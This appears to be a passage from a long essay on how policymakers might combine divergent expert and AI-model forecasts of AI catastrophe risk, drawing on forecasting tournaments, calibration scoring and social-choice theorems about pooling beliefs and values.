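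For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure: the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the scale into four parts, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares the expert actually got and p₁ to p₄ the ideal ones, the mismatch is

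I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With N questions, the score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p). The information score measures how much narrower the expert's ranges are than an even spread over the whole scale. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight in a linear pool, and anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight.

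Two imaginary experts answer 20 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The first always gives a range 50 points wide, and the second always gives one 10 points wide.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four parts | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.00014 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.23 | 0.0002 |

Half the answers fell outside the confident expert's ranges, although only a tenth should have. Even without a cut-off, the cautious expert would get 99.9% of the weight. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, but information scores rarely do, so precision mostly helps to distinguish between experts who are already well calibrated.

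In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the resulting pool on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The gain came from precision, since the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones on the held-out questions, though somewhat worse calibrated. An engineer who needs a usable range may welcome that trade, but someone guarding against a catastrophe might prefer the wider range that equal weights give.

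The method also assumes that an expert who does well on the seed questions will do well on the target question, so the two need to be similar. A volcanologist can answer seed questions about past eruptions, but the obvious seed questions for AI catastrophe concern test scores, company revenues and minor incidents, none of which involves people losing control of a system more capable than they are. Forecasts can also be accurate in most areas but biased in the one that matters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

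### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The questions could still distinguish good forecasters from poor ones, because educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

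Every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor in favour of the experts, which is their probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
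| Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Multiplying the four factors gives 65. A policymaker who had trusted the two groups equally would then favour the experts by more than 98 to 2. But the four results are far from independent, since the same advances in language models produced all of them. If the policymaker counted them as one result with a typical factor of about 2.8, the split would be only 74 to 26 in the experts' favour.

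Results on climate technology are a further reason for caution. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI, where progress was fast. They would show this pattern if they tended to expect rapid advances in their own subject, even if they had no special insight into AI.

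Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Using the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than predicting no change, but not better than extending the trend.

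This result does not necessarily favour the sceptics, who assume at the outset that the world changes slowly, because the trend in AI was itself fast. Extending the trend, the rule that did best, can lead to either of the priors the policymaker was trying to choose between. It leads forecasters to expect very capable systems soon if they apply it to AI abilities, but no extinction if they apply it to the record of human extinctions.

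The tournament's most accurate short-range forecasters did not share a view of the long-range risks, although the organisers had hoped they would. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant. This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. But consulting the most accurate participants would not have helped a policymaker choose between 0.38% and 3%.

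More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9, but a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. The policymaker will therefore learn very little about whom to trust if AGI is slow to arrive.

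### Forecasts that have since come due

In a survey of 421 people about AI progress during 2025, forecasts of test scores were more accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On a measure of open-ended machine-learning research, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were much less accurate. Respondents expected three leading AI companies' yearly revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

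Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. One explanation is that people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for timelines of several decades. He differs from Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to human-level AI than Lifland does. We can't tell from a year of benchmark results which of them is right, because they interpret those results differently.

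The most striking recent outcome came in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, and in 25 years mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. At the historical rate of one solution in 25 years, the chance of another by the end of 2027 was about 9%, so the median expert's estimate for AI was close to the historical rate for all of humanity.

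A year later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute expertise in the subject. By early December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the prize problems.

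An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such surprise doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. The result does help distinguish between individual panellists. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, and the outcome favours a 50% forecast over a 10% one by a factor of five. But it doesn't help us choose between experts, superforecasters and the public, because the three groups gave similar answers.

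Some low forecasts may not have been mistakes about AI. Many forecasters who gave low figures noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought made 2027 almost impossible. Others argued that the problems needed deep new concepts beyond the reach of existing AI. Only the second group was wrong about what AI could do, but a policymaker who looked only at the percentages would mark both groups down equally.

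Forecasters were surprised even when the event was close. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year. He says they have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, though some of the experts he describes don't think anything has gone wrong. These experts have some grounds for their view. If AI advances faster than expected, dozens of forecasts will fail in the same direction at once, so a long list of failures may provide only a few independent pieces of evidence. But this overlap is a weaker explanation for errors that go in the same direction for several years.

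### Who changed their mind?

Panellists have raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who were surveyed in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. Both times, they estimated AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

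| Average expected level by 2040 | Wave 1, 2025 | Wave 8, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters moved. We would expect this from people who had thought the intervening progress less likely and then saw it happen. But individual changes varied a lot around the average. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one and 11% fell by more than one.

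On some questions about AI's abilities, the superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group. The median forecast among both superforecasters and experts was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. These forecasts all predate the Navier-Stokes result.

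### Does being right about capabilities count for catastrophe?

The experts' better record on AI tests would matter most if the two groups disagreed about catastrophe because they disagreed about capabilities. The 2022 figures allow a rough estimate of how much the disagreement about capabilities contributed. The superforecasters' probability of extinction was about a thirteenth of the experts' figure, but it rose to a third of that figure on the condition that transformative AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters could therefore accept everything the experts had said about progress and still defend a threefold difference.

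The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration could not take even that first step, because they already expected powerful AI this century. Solving a famous equation has little bearing on whether such AI would displace humans soon or kill nearly everyone.

A policymaker might still reason that people who understood AI's progress better probably also understand its dangers better. How much this should change her view depends on how strongly she thinks good judgment about one goes with good judgment about the other. Suppose she starts out trusting both groups equally on each subject, and the results make her 95% sure that the experts understand capabilities better. In the tournament, the experts put the chance of extinction at 3%, and the other group put it at 0.38%.

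| Chance that whoever is better on capabilities is also better on catastrophe | Her weight on the experts | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 59% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 86% | 2.6% |

A 60% link barely changes the answer, even though the evidence about capabilities is very strong. She would need separate evidence to justify a 90% link, and the near-zero correlations from the tournament don't provide it. She should also use current forecasts, because if superforecasters have already raised their estimates in response to what AI has done, giving the experts extra weight for the same events may count them twice.

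Conditional forecasts connect capabilities to harm more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Participants expected AI to reach these abilities only after 2030, but AI systems had already reached some of them.

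Here an error about capabilities does carry over to risk, because the experts had said in advance how much the capability would change their risk estimate. Unless they have found a new reason for reassurance, their estimate should now be nearer 1.5%. This holds whether or not good forecasters of AI are also good forecasters of epidemics. The policymaker could ask both sides of the AI dispute to say in advance how much particular events would change their estimates. However, the sceptics' conditional forecasts in 2023 moved so little that most single events would leave their estimates well below the concerned group's.

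### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

When outcomes won't be known in time to score forecasts, organisers need another way to reward careful work. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which a forecaster earns more the closer they come to what other skilled forecasters say.

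In reciprocal scoring, two teams work separately and each must predict the other's median. If a team believes the other is competent and trying to find the truth, its best strategy is to look for the truth too, since both should end up near it. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters rewarded for predicting one another were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right.

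In that test, evidence could pull both teams towards the same answer. Without such evidence, the scoring rule would reward any number that participants all expect each other to give. If 5% is the figure people have seen most often in surveys of AI risk, both teams can say 5% and score perfectly, whatever the risk is. A participant who believes the risk is 0.1% but expects the others to say 3% scores best by writing 3%. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking for personal beliefs separately, as the tournament did, but then those beliefs aren't rewarded.

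Predicting others' conclusions mainly requires good judgment about the evidence when everyone shares a prior, but when priors differ it also requires knowing where the others started, which is knowledge about people rather than AI. The choice of whom to predict then largely determines who looks skilled. Someone who answered 0.4% for extinction by 2100 would score very well against the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and poorly against the AI experts' 3%. The organiser has to choose a target group before scoring starts, which also means choosing a prior.

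### Could an AI model supply the prior?

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as very good human forecasters. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind a year later. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a summer forecasting competition on Metaculus. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier and far too little to be statistically significant.

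In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking such models about catastrophes. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, takes the unweighted median of forecasts from four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with the human panel's answers from May and June.

| AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | Four AI models | Panel experts |
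|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the models gave 19% and the experts 10%, so most of the difference seems to come from AI. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, about a fivefold difference in odds, so an official who replaced the human panel with a single model would still have to decide which one to use.

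Models learn from what people have written, including decades of argument about AI risk, so a policymaker can't assume that a model's prior is neutral just because the model has no career or allegiance to protect. Models can also look up the latest figures. According to the project page for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches and reads sources before submitting a probability and a short rationale. A model may well find the panel's 5%, read the reasons behind it and take them into account. Anyone who then pools the model's answer with the panel's as separate evidence will count the experts' judgment twice.

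The answers aren't a plain average of the training text either. If they were, models trained on largely overlapping text would probably not differ by a factor of five. It is also unclear what such an average would include, since most relevant text, such as histories of technology and industrial accident reports, contains no estimate of AI risk. After a model has learned from text, developers also reward it for some ways of answering over others, which may affect how readily it gives an alarming number. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so even if they agreed, that would be weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated experts.

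Models seem to share errors with each other and with people. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, a much worse result than the ten best bots achieved. Independent errors would largely have cancelled out in so large a team. Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated the pace of AI progress. If models had an independent view of the subject, we might expect their errors to differ from people's.

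Good scores on ordinary questions also leave doubts about conditional forecasts, which are more useful. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on them. In AIRO's conditional questions, each model's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose if AI capabilities were assumed to reach a level that, by the model's own forecast, they had only a one-in-four chance of exceeding within six months. For the group, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. That factor matters to the policymaker because it connects what AI can do to how dangerous it is, but nobody can score it yet.

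Researchers at the institute are trying to test this kind of reasoning in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how often each outcome occurs and what caused it. In principle, they could let civilisations collapse hundreds of times and find out which forecasters judge rare disasters well. That would supply the seed questions that AI catastrophe lacks, but only for a game world with rules that are already written.

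A developer could also train a model only on texts written before computers existed, or on everything except writing about AI risk, an experiment that is impossible with people. The model's first answer would be much closer to a prior than any survey figure. Someone would still have to choose the texts, and a model trained mostly on accounts of engineering successes would probably answer differently from one trained mostly on accounts of extinctions and conquests.

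## Can a group choose a policy without agreeing on a prior?

A group often has to choose a policy before its forecasters agree. Suppose an AI safety measure would sacrifice 1% of everything at stake and halve the risk of catastrophe. It is worth adopting if the risk is above 2%. The linear pool of the sceptic's 0.12% and the concerned forecaster's 20% is 10.1%, well above that threshold, but the geometric pool is 1.7%, just below it.

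Changing the weights can reverse either result. The measure passes under the linear pool once the concerned forecaster has about 9.5% of the weight, and under the geometric pool at about 53%. A forecaster who knows how the policymaker will use the number may also be able to reverse the result by misreporting. With equal weights, the concerned forecaster could raise the geometric pool just above 2% by saying 26% instead of 20%. The sceptic couldn't reverse the linear result this way, because the linear pool can't fall below 10%.

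The forecasters could look for a policy they both support instead of pooling their probabilities. If the measure cost only 0.05% of the stakes, both would vote for it, because even the sceptic expects it to save 0.06%. Economists usually treat such agreement as decisive, following the Pareto principle that a group should prefer one option to another if every member does.

### Differing in beliefs and values at once

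These two forecasters want the same things and disagree only about the risk. Most real groups also disagree about what they want, which makes the Pareto principle hard to satisfy.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered a group that chooses as a rational individual would, by maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They required the group's probabilities to depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values. If all members have the same probabilities, the group must adopt them, and it must never choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that only a dictatorship over beliefs, in which the group always adopts the same member's probabilities, meets all these conditions.

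Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result using only one fixed set of preferences. A weak form of the Pareto principle allows only dictatorship, provided that no member's beliefs or values are a blend of the others'. A stronger form, under which the group must side with anyone who has a preference when nobody opposes it, rules out even dictatorship, because a group that followed an indifferent dictator would ignore a member who had a preference. The working paper, *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), notes an exception to this last result when everyone has the same probabilities or the same values. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish had proved in 1989 that if two people differ in both, the only expected-utility preferences that respect everything they agree on are their own.

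*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example that shows why. Two gentlemen are considering a duel to the death. Each would like to win, would much rather call off the duel than lose, and is 85% sure he will win.

| | Value if the first man wins | Value if the second man wins | Value of no duel | Expected value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
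| First man | 1 | −5 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Second man | −5 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Group, with equal weights | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Both men want to fight, but a group that averages their beliefs and values would stop them. Giving one man more weight hardly helps. Even if the group adopts the first man's values entirely, it will favour the duel only if he also has 97.6% of the weight on beliefs. If each man were only 83.4% sure of winning, which is barely enough to make him fight, the first man would need 99.9%. The Pareto principle covers every choice the group might face, including those that its members all barely favour, so one man needs all the weight.

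### Agreement for contradictory reasons

The duellists agree to fight only because they want opposite outcomes and each expects to win. If either man persuaded the other about who would win, the duel would be off. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that a shared preference binds society only if people also share their reasons for it. Each duellist can rationally defend his choice, but no observer could accept both defences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler similarly argue that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, though they don't argue that it shouldn't happen.

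A hypothetical law would require a licence to train the most powerful AI systems. One party wants AI to develop more slowly and is 80% sure that licensing will slow it down. The other wants faster development and is 80% sure that licensing will speed it up by replacing a patchwork of local rules. Each party assigns a value of 1 to the pace it wants and −1 to the other, and the law itself reduces each party's value by 0.1. Both expect a gain of 0.5, so both vote for it. But whatever the law does to the pace, one party's gain will be the other's loss, and both will still lose the 0.1.

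A parliament could still legitimately pass this law. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, under which a decision is legitimate because the people or their representatives made it, whatever they privately prefer. The vote would give the law authority but would be poor evidence that the law is a good idea.

Mongin's standard may be too demanding. He counts a person's particular probabilities among their reasons, so the sceptic and the concerned forecaster don't fully share their reasons for backing the measure that costs 0.05%. But their agreement on that measure would survive if either persuaded the other to adopt their probabilities, while their agreement on licensing would not. This difference seems to be what matters to a policymaker.

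Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto principle to choices that depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, such as the toss of a fair coin. If every member is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They proved that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities and values are each a linear combination of the members' own.

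A condition about undisputed events also constrains what the group can believe about disputed ones. If every member gives an event a 50% chance, each is indifferent between a prize if it happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. Now suppose each member considers two disputed events equally likely, but the members disagree about how likely. If the group gave the two events different probabilities, one could combine half of one event with half of the other's complement to build an event that every member puts at 50% and the group doesn't. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities for it, and by a similar argument, the dependence must be linear.

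The theorem supports the linear pool, under which the AI measure passes if the two forecasters have equal weights. But it doesn't determine the weights, and without further conditions it even permits a dictatorship.

### Two objections to averaging everything

Even agreement on a probability can be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes complementary ignorance, in which people agree on a probability only because each has different private information. In Liang's example with four states, two people each gave an event a 50% chance, though together they knew enough to be certain of it. The restricted Pareto principle would still make their group give the event a 50% chance.

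Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, raises the familiar objection about timing and shows that timing can change a group's decision. He alters the duel so that the second man doesn't mind dying and may have a superior weapon. Both men still want to fight. They then learn that the weapon doesn't exist, and each updates correctly.

| Expected value of the duel to the group | Before the news | After the news |
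|---|---|---|
| Linear pool of the men's updated beliefs | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Linear pool of their old beliefs, then updated | −0.75 | +0.08 |
| Geometric pool, in either order | −0.74 | +0.01 |

If the group pools beliefs linearly, whether it approves the duel or calls it off depends on whether it pools them before or after the news. Dietrich proved that a group can maximise expected utility and also update by Bayes' rule only if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. The proof assumes that small changes in opinion don't cause jumps in the group's preferences, and that the group respects unanimity at least when its members agree on every probability.

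The theorem doesn't justify the geometric pool's rejection of the AI measure, because it doesn't hold when there are only two states, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe. With three states, the geometric pool can also reject a policy that people with the same values all favour. In the earlier example, the sceptic assigns 90% to no powerful AI, 9.88% to safe powerful AI and 0.12% to catastrophe, while the concerned forecaster assigns them 12%, 68% and 20%. A policy would gain 0.11 if powerful AI never arrives, lose 1 if it arrives safely and gain 4 if there is a catastrophe. The sceptic expects a gain of 0.005 and the concerned forecaster a gain of 0.13, but the geometric pool gives the group an expected loss of 0.27.

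A linear pool could never do this. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues for groups whose members may each hold several probability functions. If such a group respects unanimity whenever its members want the same things, every probability function it uses must be a weighted average of its members' functions. Dietrich could reply that the sceptic and the concerned forecaster support this policy for different reasons, since the sceptic mostly expects the small gain and the concerned forecaster mostly expects the large one.

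Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, proves that a decision-maker must always follow the same expert if she respects the experts' unanimous preferences, thinks better of an option whenever all the experts do, and gets the same result whether she pools their views before or after news arrives. Yang would drop the timing requirement, because news is also evidence about the experts. For the AI measure, most policymakers would probably find it harder to defend going against a consensus of the experts than getting a result that depends on when they pooled the experts' views.

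### Ruling out bets

Two proposals from economics try to identify the agreements that deserve respect without deciding whose beliefs are right.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) adds a condition to the Pareto principle. Everyone involved must prefer the change given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single belief under which all of them would prefer it, whether or not anyone actually holds that belief.

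In one of their examples, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet a dollar on it. The bet fails the test because no shared belief could make both of them expect to win. In another, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million or lose $1 million. She gives it a 90% chance of success but can't face the risk. Barry gives it only 30%, but he is willing to fund it for half the profit. This deal passes because it would suit both of them at any shared probability above one in six, even though their beliefs are as far apart as many rival forecasts.

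The licensing law fails because there is no single probability of it slowing AI down at which both parties gain. The party that wants slower development gains only if that probability is above 55%, and the other gains only if it is below 45%. A regulator could work this out from what each party wants, without knowing what either believes, which helps when people have reasons to misstate their beliefs.

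The added condition makes no difference among people who want the same things, because if the sceptic and the concerned forecaster both support a policy, either one's belief would justify it for both. The condition can expose a false consensus among people who want different things, but it doesn't apply when people disagree about a policy, as the sceptic and the forecaster do about the measure that costs 1%.

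The shared belief can also be one that everybody considers absurd. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler allow this because, when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong and all of them may be wrong. But they acknowledge that someone could get almost any deal approved by adding a state in which it brings everyone eternal bliss. Supporters of the licensing law could add a future in which licensed AI cures every disease and both parties are delighted. The law would then pass even if both parties assigned that future zero probability.

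### Trying every blend of beliefs

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between two economists about a pillow. Joe was 90% sure that it had a natural filling, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected to gain $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever was right.

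Their belief-neutral criterion generalises this reasoning. A planner evaluates each option using one person's beliefs for everybody, then another's, then every weighted average of them. An option is belief-neutral superior to another if it is at least as good for the group under all of these beliefs and better under some. The pillow bet is worse than not betting under all of them, and the licensing law is also inferior under all of them if both parties count equally.

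The planner has to evaluate the AI measure at every risk from the sceptic's 0.12% to the concerned forecaster's 20%. The measure loses 0.94% of the stakes at the lowest risk and gains 9% at the highest, changing sign at 2%, so the criterion can't rank it against doing nothing. The same is true of any measure that halves the risk and costs between 0.06% and 10% of the stakes, a range that probably includes most of the policies people argue about.

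Brunnermeier and colleagues foresaw such cases. If Bob had feared that the pillow was poisonous, cutting it open might have protected the public, and the bet would have been good under his beliefs and bad under Joe's. When the criterion gives no answer, they advise the planner not to intervene in the market. For the AI measure, this default produces the outcome the sceptic prefers. It may be sensible for financial trades that people can reverse or insure against, but it is harder to justify when one side expects a permanent catastrophe.

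They also assume that the planner knows some of the beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they set aside people whose priors simply differ. This assumption justifies the planner in ignoring people's own expectations. A policymaker who thinks that both of her forecasters may be rational would need another reason to override them. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) extends this approach to a planner who worries that the individuals' models are wrong and has to choose which model to use.

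### Keeping more than one prior

The policymaker could also decline to merge the forecasts. She would then hold a credal set, which is a set of probability functions, and update each one on new evidence. The set accurately records the panel's disagreement, but she still needs a rule for acting on it, and different rules can lead to very different policies. Suppose she can do nothing, adopt the measure that costs 1% and halves the risk, or adopt a drastic one that costs 6% and cuts the risk by 90%.

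| Expected loss, as a share of the stakes | If the risk is 0.12% | If it is 1.7% | If it is 10.1% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.12% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Moderate measure | 1.06% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 11% |
| Drastic measure | 6.01% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 8% |

Under a unanimity rule, she departs from the status quo only if every member of the set favours the change. The sceptic favours neither measure, so she does nothing. This rule gives the least worried member a veto. Any of the seven people who answered zero in the 2022 tournament could have blocked every measure with a cost.

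Maximin expected utility means choosing the option whose worst expected result across the set is best. The worst figures here are 20%, 11% and 8%, so she adopts the drastic measure, as she would if she had consulted only the concerned forecaster. She would accept a loss of up to 10% of the stakes to halve the risk. If she added Irving, who puts the risk at about 50%, to the panel, she would accept a loss of up to 25%, however many sceptics were on it.

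Under maximin, a different member can supply the worst case for each option, so the rule doesn't always favour the people most afraid of AI. Suppose a new member thinks the drastic measure would hand the lead to a careless rival and so create a 10% chance of an equally bad catastrophe. The drastic measure's worst expected loss is now at least 16%, and the policymaker switches to the moderate one.

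A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Kyburg and Pittarelli call such options E-admissible, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi. If the set contains only the two forecasters' probabilities, she may do nothing or adopt the drastic measure, but not the moderate one, which neither forecaster thinks is best. If the set also contains every weighted average of their probabilities, the moderate measure becomes admissible, since it is best for any risk between 2% and 12.5%. Kyburg and Pittarelli object that adding the averages can create needless indecision, because it gives her more options but no way to choose among them. However, the extra option might be welcome to someone looking for a compromise.

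All of these rules depend on who is in the set. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a society that keeps only weighted averages of its members' priors, so it adds no uncertainty beyond their disagreement. That prevents the policymaker from inventing an extreme view, but she still has to decide whom to count as a member. Dropping the extremes doesn't help much either, because even the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates ranged widely.

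Yang analyses a rule that considers a range of weightings of the experts instead of one, and chooses the option whose worst result across that range is best. If the policymaker is willing to give the concerned forecaster from 10% to 40% of the weight, the risk lies between 2.1% and 8.1%, and the moderate measure is best across that whole range. The policymaker can then decide without settling on one prior, but only because she has ruled out weights near zero and near one.

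### Compromises and bargains

If nobody can show whose prior is right, the group can look for a settlement its members consider fair, without claiming that the number behind the policy is the true risk.

Kyburg and Pittarelli discuss a rule of this kind from Savage. The group calculates how much worse each option is for each member than the one that member thinks best, then chooses the option whose largest loss is smallest. With the moderate measure, the sceptic loses 0.94% of the stakes compared with doing nothing, and the concerned forecaster loses 3% compared with the drastic measure. The concerned forecaster would lose 12% if the group did nothing, and the sceptic would lose 5.9% with the drastic measure, so the group adopts the moderate measure. Unlike maximin, Savage's rule takes both sides' complaints into account, but it too is sensitive to who is admitted. If the concerned forecaster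 said 50%, the group would adopt the drastic measure.

Members could also pay each other. Suppose sceptics and concerned people each own half of what is at stake and would split the cost of the moderate measure equally. By each side's own estimate, the sceptics would lose 0.47% of the total stakes and the concerned people would gain 4.5%. If the concerned people paid the sceptics any amount between those two figures, both sides would expect to be better off. The deal also passes the no-betting test, because both sides would expect to gain if they all believed the risk was 20%.

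Together, the two sides expect to gain 4.03% of the stakes. The policymaker would calculate the same figure from the linear pool by taking half of 10.06% and subtracting the 1% cost. The figures match because adding up the two sides' expected gains weights each side's probability by its share of the stakes. When people can pay each other freely, a deal is possible if their gains add up to more than their losses. The bargainers therefore make the same choice as a policymaker using the linear pool, although none of them has to accept 10.1% as the risk. If the concerned people owned only 5% of the stakes, the weighted risk would be 1.1% and there would be no deal.

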